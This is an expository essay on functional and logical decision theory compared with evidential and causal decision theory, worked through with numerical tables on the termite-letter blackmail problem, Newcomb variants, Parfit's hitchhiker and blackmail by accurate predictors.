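In this case, devised by James Joyce, an agent is aiming a gun at a despot. Killing him would improve life in her country, but shooting and missing would make it much worse. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0.

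Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so a follower of EDT values shooting at about −16.7 and does not shoot. A follower of CDT starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that she has the lesion, so she values shooting at 2. As she becomes more inclined to shoot, she thinks the lesion more likely, and at 25% shooting is no better than not shooting. Soares and Levinstein also consider a version in which nearly everyone with the lesion shoots and almost no one else does. In that version, followers of CDT shoot a quarter of the time and lose 7.5 on average, while people who never shoot lose nothing.

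Soares and Levinstein rule out an arrow in the FDT graph from the lesion to the output of the decision function. For given inputs, the function's output is fixed, and a lesion can no more change it than it can change the sum of 6288 and 1048. The lesion has to affect the act by some other route. The story does not specify that route, but Soares and Levinstein work through one possibility.

Suppose that everyone is either trigger-happy or timid. Trigger-happy people shoot automatically with probability *y*, and timid people hold fire automatically with probability *y*. Otherwise, both do whatever the FDT function returns. People with the lesion are trigger-happy with probability *x*, and people without it are timid with probability *x*. The function makes a difference only in the remaining fraction 1 − *y* of cases, and there the lesion is as common as in the whole population. Returning "shoot"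 instead of "abstain" therefore adds

(1 − *y*) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2*y*

which is positive unless *y* is 1, so the function returns "shoot".

Shooting can be the better choice even though shooters do badly on average. With *y* = 0.9 and *x* = 8/9, a population whose function returns "abstain" matches the story, since 80% of people with the lesion shoot and 10% of the rest do. The average result is −4. If the function returns "shoot", those shares rise to 90% and 20%, but the average improves to −3.8. People who shoot still lose about 11 each on average, while those who hold fire lose nothing, but most of that loss comes from people who would have fired whatever the function returned.

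The example also shares a weakness with the smoking lesion. Under this wiring, no values of *x* and *y* give 80% and 10% in a population whose function returns "shoot", so the statistics must describe people who decide differently from the agent. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that filling in the details differently would produce different problems with different answers, so a correlation and a mention of the brain are not enough to determine what depends on the decision.

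### Predictors who go by nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) objects that hardly any real predictor would model the agent. A predictor just has to beat chance, and might do so by looking only at nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might instead go by the agent's past behavior, or paint the transparent box the agent's favorite color. An FDT agent would treat these links as merely statistical and take both boxes, but would take one box from an equally accurate predictor who had modeled them. MacAskill thinks that people who favor one-boxing never cared how the predictor made the prediction.

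Many of the people who replied to MacAskill accept that FDT recommends two boxes here and think that it should. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, an English agent cannot get the million, whatever she chooses. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* extends the point to the Scots, who do best of all by taking both boxes after the predictor has expected them to take one. EDT also recommends two boxes to anyone who knows her own nationality, since her choice then gives her no further evidence about the prediction. It is therefore doubtful that intuition favors one-boxing in this version.

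Predictions based on past behavior are harder to classify. If the agent has faced the same problem before with the same information and goals, her earlier choice was an output of the same function on the same input, so a prediction based on that choice depends on the function's output. If the earlier problem was only somewhat similar, it is less clear whether the prediction depends on that output. The decision theorist Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, suggests that even a prediction based on nationality could involve some dependence. Perhaps a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that shapes how they think about such choices. If a Scottish agent reasoned differently, those Scots might too, although the change may be too small to affect the forecast.

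An agent seldom knows exactly how a predictor works. With Newcomb's payoffs, she should take one box if she thinks there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the prediction follows from a model of her. This brings FDT closer to the ordinary one-boxer's intuition than MacAskill allows, though only because the prize is so large.

MacAskill also argues that FDT relies on a sharp distinction that doesn't exist in nature. Suppose that a physical process, such as a lesion, both makes people take one box and puts money in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that, instead of the process filling the box, someone looks for signs of it in each agent and puts in the money if she finds them. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box because a person is making predictions, and he finds this arbitrary. He then imagines making the process more and more like a mind,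 until at some point a tiny physical change reverses FDT's recommendation.

A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* answered that adding a person changes nothing in the onlooker example. The onlooker bases the prediction on the physical process, which would be the same whatever the agent's function returned, so FDT still recommends taking two boxes. *Pragmatic FDT* reaches the same conclusion about a predictor who checks for a gene that accompanies two-boxing 99.9% of the time. FDT's recommendation depends on whether the prediction responds to the function's output, regardless of whether a person makes the prediction.

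The remaining case is the series in which the process gradually becomes a mind. According to several replies, any theory that picks the best option switches suddenly at some point. If one hotel gradually becomes more expensive than another, a traveler switches hotels at some particular price. In Newcomb's problem, the value of one-boxing rises smoothly with *q*, and the two options are equally good at the point where the recommendation changes.

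This reply works if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure whether the dependence exists. It works less well for an agent who knows everything about a borderline predictor and still has to decide whether its machinery counts as a model of her. She has no ordinary uncertainty left to quantify, so she needs a graded account of similarity between functions, a theory that Soares and Levinstein say is missing.

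The termite letter avoids these difficulties. Suppose the sender predicts each response from nationality alone. The letter's arrival then no longer depends on the homeowner's decision function. Whether she has termites never depended on it, so refusing is still $1,000 better than paying. An LDT agent should refuse however crude or sophisticated the sender is.

### Whether two systems run the same function

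MacAskill's deeper worry is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that puts a minus sign in front of its answer exactly when ours would not. The foreign machine computes a different function if the sign means the same abroad as it does here, but the same function in different notation if the sign's meaning is reversed there. In MacAskill's view, there is no fact beyond the two physical processes about which reading is correct. If so, it is also indeterminate whether a predictor has run the agent's function, and therefore whether the agent should take one box.

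He adds that, on most accounts of computation, one process can run many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as an agent's decision function, she would have to imagine the economy changing too whenever she imagined a different output.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives the most detailed recent answer. It does not try to say when two algorithms are really the same. It asks whether someone can find a translation between them. Let *f* and *g* be two functions, let α translate inputs of *f* into inputs of *g*, and let β translate outputs in the same way. The functions match if

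*g*(α(*x*)) = β(*f*(*x*))

for every input *x* that matters to the decision. With the two calculators, α leaves each sum alone and β adds or removes the minus sign, so they match whatever the foreign manufacturer intended. The translation can also be partial. Two prisoners need not have every thought in common, so long as both cooperate or both defect.

This test would be too easy to pass if the agent could invent any translation after the fact. *Pragmatic FDT* therefore has her start from CDT's choice and look for translations she can support with ordinary evidence, such as shared source code or a long search that found no inputs on which the two systems differ. She weights each translation by the probability that it holds, and departs from CDT only when she expects to gain by doing so. Nobody has proposed a usable translation between a brain and the American economy, so she ignores the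 possibility of one.

The evidence for a translation doesn't involve payoffs. The agent considers expected gain only when deciding whether to act on the translation, so payoffs don't determine what depends on what. A drawback of this approach is that an agent who fails to find a real match acts as a follower of CDT would, so two people in the same situation can both be right to choose differently.

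Demski argues instead that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations are taking place, for instance to say whether an animal is suffering. He also thinks that an agent's views about dependence may be partly subjective, as her probabilities are, though he grants that less indeterminacy is better.

The problem remains open. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that even a complete theory of logically impossible suppositions would yield only what they call "Self-FDT". Agents following it would reliably cooperate only with agents running exactly the same source code. Extending cooperation beyond exact copies would require knowing when two agents are similar enough, and the answer might vary between decisions.

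Treating too many facts as dependent on a decision can also cause trouble. In his critique *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children and is sure that they would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act, which is perfectly possible.

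In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the function takes the agent's beliefs and goals as inputs, so the father matters only if his beliefs and goals matched his son's in the relevant respects. The story more or less stipulates this by giving the two men the same choice, which makes the father a twin from an earlier generation. FDT then gives the advice that Schwarz finds absurd. In the case of the termite letter, a homeowner gets the same answer about the termites whether she supposes that she is the kind of person who pays or that her function returns "pay".

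Indeterminacy about computation does little harm in XOR blackmail either. Suppose nobody can say whether the sender's strange model of the homeowner matches her decision function. It is then unclear whether the letter depends on her output, but the termites still don't, so she refuses to pay. She would have a problem only if a theory of computation were so permissive that the termites counted, under some contrived translation, as running her decision function. There would then be as much reason to say that the infestation depends on her output as that a twin's choice does. LDT can leave many borderline cases unsettled, but it has to exclude this one. It could require that someone be able to state the translation before looking inside the walls.

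## How a logical decision theory evaluates the letter

A homeowner who accepts that the letter depends on her decision function, and that the termites do not, still needs a rule for turning those two facts into a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares write the FDT rule as

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* is the probability distribution representing her beliefs, and *G* is her graph of logical and causal dependencies. *x* is her observation, here the letter, and *a* is an act she might choose. As before, E(V) is expected utility and do(...) marks an intervention in Pearl's sense. "Argmax over *a*" selects the act with the highest expected utility.

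"FDT" appears on both sides of the equation with different meanings. On the left it is the act that the theory recommends. Inside the do(...) it names a variable in the homeowner's own model, which stands for the output of her decision function on the inputs *P*, *G* and *x*. She can use this variable without knowing its value, just as she can write "6288 + 1048" before adding it up. The model has to refer to itself, because *P* and *G* are part of the variable's name. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless, because a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

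For comparison, a follower of CDT chooses the act that maximizes

E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

A follower of CDT sets her physical act, whereas a follower of FDT sets the output of her function. The follower of CDT also conditions on what she has seen, so she discards every possibility in which she would have seen something else. The follower of FDT discards no possibilities, because in her rule the observation *x* only determines which variable to set. A homeowner with a letter sets her function's output on the input "letter", and one without a letter sets its output on the input "no letter".

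### The graph and the arithmetic

The graph for the termite letter has few parts.

| Variable | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Infestation | Nothing else in the graph |
| Function's output on "letter" | Nothing else in the graph |
| Letter | Infestation and output on "letter" |
| Act | Output on "letter" if it comes, otherwise output on "no letter" |
| Utility | Infestation and act |

Changing the output on "letter" changes whether the letter comes and what the homeowner does if it comes. The graph has no arrow from the output to the infestation, so the probability of termites doesn't change.

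Yudkowsky and Soares do not give the arithmetic. The calculation below assumes a 1% prior probability of termites and a perfect predictor.

| | Output "pay" | Output "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| **Termites (1%)** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| **No termites (99%)** | Letter, pays $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| **Average loss** | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Refusing is better by $990 on average, which is what a follower of EDT loses by being disposed to pay. She never compares the average results of a policy of paying and a policy of refusing, because she first conditions on having received the letter.

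The damage from termites is the same in both columns, so it cancels out. What remains is the $1,000 payment multiplied by the probability that a payer gets a letter. If termites have probability *p* and the predictor is right with probability *r*, whatever the state of the house, refusing is better by

$1,000 × (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*)

A policy of paying never has a lower expected cost than a policy of refusing. With a 1% prior probability of termites, the difference is $980.20 if the predictor is right 99% of the time and $500 if she is right half the time. If she is always wrong, it is still $10, because her letters then reach payers only when they have termites. Under FDT, unlike EDT, paying is not worthwhile at any level of accuracy, and a lower price or greater termite damage would not change that.

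Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy instead of a single output. That makes no difference here, because a homeowner who gets no letter has nobody to pay.

A homeowner who doesn't condition on the letter can still respond to it, because her function can return one output when a letter comes and another when it doesn't. Suppose that an emergency treatment costs $500 and prevents $20,000 of the damage if there are termites. Ordering it for every house would lose money, because at a 1% prior it would save only $200 on average. But suppose her function returns "refuse, and order the treatment" on the input "letter". Someone who refuses gets a letter only if she has termites, so she orders the treatment only when she needs it, and her average loss falls from $10,000 to $9,805. She then uses the letter as the free warning that LessWrong describes, although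 she has evaluated her options from the 1% prior throughout.

### Four worlds

Soares defended this way of reasoning against an anonymous correspondent in an exchange MIRI published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. The correspondent was suspicious of perfect predictors. If the homeowner has the letter and pays, then either her house is free of termites or the predictor was wrong, so it seemed to the correspondent that she could change whether she has termites. The correspondent concluded that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best for someone who knows she will receive a letter.

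Soares replied by listing four possible worlds, one for each combination of letter or no letter and termites or no termites. The predictor's accuracy rules out two of them, and the homeowner's choice determines which two. If she would refuse to pay, the worlds that remain are the one with both a letter and termites and the one with neither. If she would pay, the worlds that remain are the one with only a letter and the one with only termites.

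Each pair contains one world with termites and one without, and with a 1% prior these have probabilities of 1% and 99% in both pairs. Her choice determines which pair is consistent but doesn't affect the probability of termites. Paying the $1,000 only changes when she gets letters, so that they come in the worlds without termites instead of the worlds with them. The correspondent had wanted to start from a specified probability of termites and see whether changing strategy would also require changing that probability, and the table above shows that it would not.

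It is still odd that a choice can make a world inconsistent when the chooser may already be in it. Soares explains this from the predictor's side. To find out what the homeowner would do, the predictor has to imagine her receiving a letter while her house is sound. If she would refuse even then, the imagined situation contradicts the sending rule, so the predictor cannot send a letter to her sound house. In Soares's words, forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked". The real homeowner never finds herself in a contradictory situation, but predictors may imagine her in one, and how she would behave there affects what they do. Soares suggests that she act as if she might be in such a situation.

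Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory, where players work out what they would do at the last move even if rational players would never reach it.

Soares gives the correspondent two reasons to refuse. The first is that paying cannot affect the termites, so anyone who pays wastes $1,000. A follower of CDT would accept this reason after conditioning on the letter. The second is the comparison between the two pairs of worlds, which the homeowner makes without updating on the letter. Both reasons favor refusing in this case, but only the second is distinctive of LDT.

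### How the letter creates a correlation

The correspondent's error is tempting because, among people who receive the letter, paying does correlate with having a sound house, due to how the sender selects them. More generally, two unrelated facts can become correlated when someone looks only at cases where a common effect of both has occurred.

The philosopher Reuben Stern illustrates this in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* with a woman who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Ordinarily, the lunch restaurant's food would be no evidence about the food at dinner. But the next day she has food poisoning. When she phones the lunch restaurant and learns that its food was fine, she reasonably becomes more suspicious of dinner. In causal graphs, a common effect such as her food poisoning is called a "collider" because two arrows meet there.

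The termite letter is a collider too. The lecture notes *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023) draw the case as a network in which the homeowner's policy and the termites both affect whether a letter arrives. The notes assume a 10% chance of termites and a 50% chance that the homeowner pays. Among 1,000 homeowners in those proportions, with policy and termites independent, a perfect predictor sends letters as follows.

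| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Termites** | 50, no letter | 50, letter |
| **No termites** | 450, letter | 450, no letter |

Of the 500 people who get a letter, 50 have termites, the same 10% as in the whole population. A recipient with no idea whether she would pay therefore learns nothing from the letter about her chance of termites. She does learn that she has termites if and only if she would refuse to pay, and a follower of EDT acts on this correlation.

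### Three ways of handling the observation

A logical decision theorist could combine her observation of the letter with her intervention in at least three ways, and which one she uses determines whether this correlation affects her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares do not compare the three, but the result of each follows from the graph above, with its 1% prior and perfect predictor. In all three, she intervenes on the output of her decision function, and no arrow runs from that output to the termites.

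The agent can intervene on her decision without conditioning on the letter's arrival, as functional decision theory (FDT) does. Paying then has an expected cost of $10,990 and refusing has an expected cost of $10,000, so she refuses.

She can intervene and then condition on the letter. Suppose she sets the output to "pay" and recomputes the rest of the graph. The letter now comes only if there are no termites. She then discards the possibilities in which it didn't come, which leaves her with a sound house and a loss of $1,000. If she sets the output to "refuse" and does the same, she is left with termites and a loss of $1,000,000, so she pays. A follower of EDT gets the same figures, because nothing in the graph is upstream of the output, and setting it therefore changes the other probabilities in the same way as learning it.

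She can also condition on the letter first, hold the resulting probability of termites fixed, and then intervene. This requires a prior probability that she will pay, because how strongly the letter is evidence of termites depends on it. Suppose that before the letter came she thought there was a 1% chance that she would pay. "Termites and refuse" and "no termites and pay" were then equally likely, at 0.99% each, so the letter raises her probability of termites to 50%. If she now sets the output to "pay", then in the half of cases with termites no letter comes and she loses $1,000,000, and in the other half the letter comes and she loses $1,000. The average loss is $500,500. If she sets it to "refuse", the average loss is $500,000, so she refuses.

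| Procedure | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene, never condition | $10,990 | $10,000 | Refuse |
| Intervene, then condition on the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Condition termites on the letter, then intervene | $500,500 | $500,000 | Refuse |

If π is her probability of termites after seeing the letter, conditioning before she intervenes makes refusing better by $1,000 × (1 − π). This is positive unless she is certain of termites, in which case the two options tie, because paying would only have meant that no letter came. A homeowner who knows she follows LDT is sure she will refuse, so seeing the letter makes her certain of termites and leaves her no reason to prefer refusing. If she instead never conditions on the letter, refusing is better by $990 whatever she believes about herself.

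Two homeowners can therefore agree about which facts depend on their decisions, and one may still pay while the other refuses. A decision theory that recommends refusing must identify the logical dependencies and also include a rule for handling what the agent has already seen.

### Evidence downstream of the choice

Stern found the same difficulty in CDT when an agent has evidence about the results of her own choice, which philosophers call an "exotic" choice. In one of his examples, credited to the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in a neighborhood at random and break down its door if he has to. A resident looks into an infallible crystal ball and sees that her front door will be down tomorrow morning. She could kick it down herself, but she would hurt her foot.

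If she sets her act to "kick" and then conditions on the broken door, her kick accounts for the door, so the probability that the burglar chose her house is 1 in 1,000. If she sets her act to "don't kick" and conditions on the same evidence, a burglary becomes very likely. So she kicks down her own door, although this doesn't affect which house the burglar picks. The broken door corresponds to the letter, the burglar to the termites, and the kick to paying the $1,000.

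Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives another case, based on a real statistical pattern. Underweight babies whose mothers smoked do better than other underweight babies, because the other causes of low birth weight are more dangerous. By the same reasoning, a pregnant woman who somehow knew her baby would be underweight could conclude that she should take up smoking.

The standard advice for exotic choices is to intervene and then condition, and Stern attributes it to Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. This order is safe for a follower of CDT who gets the termite letter. The letter isn't exotic evidence for her, because it arrives before she acts and her act has no effect on it. The problem of exotic evidence arises here only for a logical decision theorist, who intervenes on her decision function, because the letter lies downstream of that function.

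Stern's remedy is to replace the evidence with an intervention that brings it about. The resident in the burglary case would suppose that something unconnected with her or the burglar had broken the door, and would then see no reason to kick it. Applied to the termite letter, this remedy means cutting both arrows that lead into the letter. The letter then arrives whatever the homeowner decides, the probability of termites stays at 1%, and paying costs $11,000 on average against $10,000 for refusing. She refuses, but only by supposing that the letter came for reasons unrelated to the sender's rule. FDT reaches the same choice while keeping the rule in the model. (Stern himself takes no stand on whether it would be right to leave the door alone, only on what a causal decision theorist ought to recommend.)

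*Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 post, discusses the corresponding choice for logical graphs. When an agent intervenes on her decision, she cuts the arrows leading into it and gives it a new value. She can then either keep everything she has observed or forget any observations downstream of the decision. In an ordinary causal graph, the choice makes no difference because everything downstream is still in the future, so she has not observed it. But in a logical graph, she may already have observed something that depends on her decision.

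The post favors forgetting the observation because of Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver rescues a traveler stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. Once in town, the traveler sees nothing to gain by paying if she keeps the observation that she is there, but if she forgets it, she sees that her rescue depends on her decision, and she pays. Forgetting has the opposite effect with the termite letter, where the homeowner pays if she keeps the observation and refuses if she forgets it.

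The post also describes a variant in which forgetting downstream facts is not enough. Early in her life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, although burning the money does not affect whether she dies. She burns the $10 if she only forgets downstream facts and then conditions on her decision, but not if she also cuts the arrows leading into her decision. It is doubtful that anyone could end up in this position because, as the post points out, an agent who never updates on observations could hardly deduce such a statement unless her death depended on burning the money.

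### A stray condition in the FDT paper

Yudkowsky and Soares are not entirely consistent in how they write observations into their formulas. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to an agent who sees two full boxes, their expression includes the condition OBS = *full*, which does not appear in their general rule.

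With that condition, the agent would have compared $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 for two, and taken both. Their calculation instead includes the possibility that box B is empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent would take both boxes if she saw box B empty, one-boxing is worth $990,010 on average and two-boxing $11,000. She therefore takes one box, even though she can see the million dollars.

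The calculation therefore agrees with the general rule and not with the displayed expression, which contains a small notational error. An agent programmed with the expression as written would take both transparent boxes and pay for the termite letter, while the general rule recommends doing neither.

### What would have happened if she had paid

Soares and Levinstein give a different argument for refusing, based on dominance. One act dominates another if it is better in some states of the world and worse in none. On receiving the letter, their FDT agent reasons that paying might change whether she would have received it, but not whether she has termites. If she has termites, she loses $1,001,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. If she doesn't, she loses $1,000 by paying and nothing by refusing, so refusing is better in both cases.

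This does not quite match Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the same agent. Suppose she has termites, has received the letter and has refused to pay. Asked what would have happened if she had paid, she answers that the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter. Without a letter she would have paid nothing, so she would have lost $1,000,000 rather than $1,001,000.

| | Pay, letter still comes | Pay, letter depends on output | Refuse |
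|---|---|---|---|
| **Termites** | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **No termites** | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

If the letter depends on the output, refusing is better than paying when there are no termites and equally good when there are. Refusing still dominates, but more weakly than Soares and Levinstein's figures suggest. The tie disappears if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, which is consistent with their description of her as "accurate". If she is right 99% of the time, a payer with termites gets a letter by mistake 1% of the time and pays $1,000, so refusing saves $10 on average even when there are termites.

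A dominance argument would not persuade a follower of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that what counts as dominance depends on how one constructs hypotheticals. Refusing dominates if one holds the termites fixed while varying the decision. A follower of EDT instead conditions on her act, and she finds paying better because she considers no case in which she receives the letter, pays, and has termites. The dominance argument makes clear what follows from holding the termites fixed, but it gives no independent reason to do so.

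A follower of CDT would use the figures in the column where the letter still comes. In Soares and Levinstein's causal graph, the infestation affects the predictor, and the predictor affects the act. The termites and the letter are both upstream of the act, so a homeowner who follows CDT holds them fixed and varies only her payment. Even if she is certain she has termites, she has a reason to refuse, because paying would raise her loss from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000.

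The homeowner believes that the predictor is infallible, yet she imagines it making a mistake when she evaluates her options. Suppose she has termites, refuses to pay, and is asked what would have happened if she had paid. She says that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. But a perfect predictor never sends the letter to someone who has termites and will pay.

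Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a hint of why CDT goes wrong in other problems. A follower of CDT who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 from a perfect predictor will say that she would have left with nothing if she had taken one box. Here too, she is imagining a predictor who makes a mistake. Imagining the alternative this way costs her the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, though it costs her nothing with the termite letter.

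A follower of FDT also cannot object merely that the imagined situation is impossible. In her own hypothetical, her function returns something it does not actually return, and the letter she is holding never arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that both theories use impossible hypotheticals. In the exchange with his correspondent, Soares argues that any deterministic agent has to imagine impossibilities to compare her options, since she will take only one of them. He thinks the disagreement is over which impossibilities she should imagine. The termite letter cannot settle that disagreement, because both sets of hypotheticals lead to the same choice.

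CDT and FDT also lead to the same results. Their followers receive letters in the same circumstances, never pay, and lose $10,000 on average with a 1% prior. XOR blackmail on its own therefore gives no reason to prefer LDT to CDT. If it were the only problem anyone faced, CDT would be the more attractive theory, because its follower reaches the right answer with an ordinary causal graph, without asking what would happen if a mathematical function returned a different value.

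## Blackmail in which the harm does depend on the decision

Unlike the sender of the termite letter, an ordinary blackmailer controls the harm she threatens, and she may leave people alone if she expects them to refuse. People who would refuse can avoid the harm this way, but they suffer it in full if the blackmailer misjudges them. FDT often recommends refusing here too, and critics find this advice much harder to accept than its advice about the letter.

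### Blackmailers who predict their victims

Soares and Fallenstein's paper introducing the first version of the letter also contains a case with a real threat, Counterfactual Blackmail. As before, the agent is an AI system that trades stocks, and a researcher has its source code and can predict it perfectly. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and it can be stopped only if the system wires her $100 million. She is very risk-averse, so she releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.

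Yudkowsky and Soares describe a simpler version called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She writes a program that will publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once started, the program sends the agent a blackmail letter, and the blackmailer can no longer stop it. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program if and only if she expects payment.

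Both blackmailers would suffer if they had to carry out the threat. The one with the program gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so on the money alone she should run it only if she is more than about 99.9% sure of payment. This is why being someone who refuses protects against blackmail. A blackmailer who didn't mind publication might threaten everybody, and then the threat would not depend on the victim's decision function, so an FDT agent would pay her.

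When the blackmail letter arrives, a follower of CDT takes it as fixed that the program is running. Paying will stop it, so she pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. A follower of EDT also pays, because she expects to lose the million if she refuses after a threat. (With an infallible blackmailer, "threat and refusal" has probability 0, so paying is the only act she can consider.) Both would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT even recommends building systems that refuse, although it recommends that a system pay once it has received the threat.

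An FDT agent refuses to pay because she considers what her decision function might return on the input "threat". If it returns "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and never runs the program, so she loses nothing.

### How much error refusal can survive

If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, no FDT agent receives the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay.

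| | Output "pay" | Output "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a threat** | 100% | 0.09% |
| **Loss if threatened** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Average loss** | $1,000 | $900 |

Refusing is better by $100 on average. An FDT agent refuses even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

Let *e* be the chance that the blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse. Refusing then costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the two are equal at *e* = 0.001, or 0.1%. An FDT agent refuses below that rate and pays above it. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of an error rate at which she pays, but by their own figures refusing would cost only $110 on average at that rate, so she would refuse. They may have meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

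If the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, the break-even error rate is the demand divided by the threatened loss. In Counterfactual Blackmail this rate is two thirds, because the researcher demands $100 million to prevent a loss of $150 million. The smaller the demand, the more accurate the blackmailer has to be before FDT recommends refusing.

FDT therefore sometimes recommends paying blackmailers. If the blackmailer in the $1,000 case is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers, someone who would pay loses $990 on average and someone who would refuse loses $10,000, so an FDT agent pays. She refuses only if the blackmailer's accuracy is above about 99.9%. With the termite letter, she refuses however accurate the blackmailer is.

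### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

FDT also tells people to pay for benefits they have already received. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveler from the desert only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 in the city. He can't make her pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Without the rescue she would die, which for her is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

In the desert, followers of CDT and EDT know that they would keep the money once safe, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. If he is right about each kind of traveler 99% of the time, those who would keep the money lose $990,000 on average, and those who would pay, including FDT agents, lose $10,990.

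Yudkowsky and Soares regard this problem as equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem. The rescue corresponds to the full box B, and the payment corresponds to the $1,000 left behind. In both problems, the agent can already see that she has the benefit worth $1,000,000, and giving up the $1,000 gains her nothing more.

In Mechanical Blackmail, too, what the agent sees depends on how she would respond to it, but the stakes are reversed. The traveler gives up a small sum to make a large benefit more likely, so paying is worthwhile if the driver predicts correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. A blackmail victim who refuses to pay risks a large loss to save a small sum, so refusing makes sense only if the blackmailer predicts her response very accurately.

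| Case | What depends on the decision function | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Termite letter** | The letter, but not the harm | Pays, because paying is good news about termites | Refuses, because paying does not remove termites | Refuses, because the termites do not depend on its output |
| **Mechanical Blackmail** | Both the letter and the harm | Pays, because refusing now means publication | Pays, because this stops the program | Refuses if the blackmailer seldom threatens refusers |
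| **Counterfactual Blackmail** | Both the message and the harm | Pays, to lose $100 million instead of $150 million | Pays, because this stops the virus | Refuses, because the researcher spares refusers |
| **Parfit's hitchhiker** | Both arrival in the city and survival | Keeps the money, being already safe | Keeps the money, for the same reason | Pays, because the driver rescues payers |
| **Transparent Newcomb** | Both what she sees and what she wins | Takes both boxes, since box B is visibly full | Takes both boxes, for the same reason | Takes one box, because the predictor fills it for one-boxers |

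Many people think the traveler should pay the driver but would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the framing explains this. The vivid image in the traveler's story is death in the desert, while in the box problem it is money left on a table. If the traveler refused to pay, she would also be betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust.

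The moral difference can also count against them, since people may approve of paying the driver because they think it honest, without accepting any argument about predictors. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz and a reader devised a case with less moral weight. A woman pays a man $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. Before paying him, she worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have paid him only $10. FDT therefore recommends returning the $9, since that leaves him with $11 rather than $10, although he already has the $20 and owes her nothing.

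### A useful disposition or a rational act

Schwarz's main objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* concerns a blackmailer who asks for only $1. The victim has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a single payment will keep it secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. She is certain she will never face anything like this again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but he considers this irrelevant to someone who already faces it: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

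A reader objected that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed, but said that FDT still recommends refusing if the blackmailer is accurate enough. If ruin costs $1,000,000, the blackmailer is accurate enough if he threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. The blogger omnizoid later proposed a more extreme case, which Heighn quotes in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* before defending FDT. In this case, a blackmailer picks one victim a year, and the chance that the victim is someone who would refuse is one in a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros). At such odds, FDT recommends refusing even extremely small demands.

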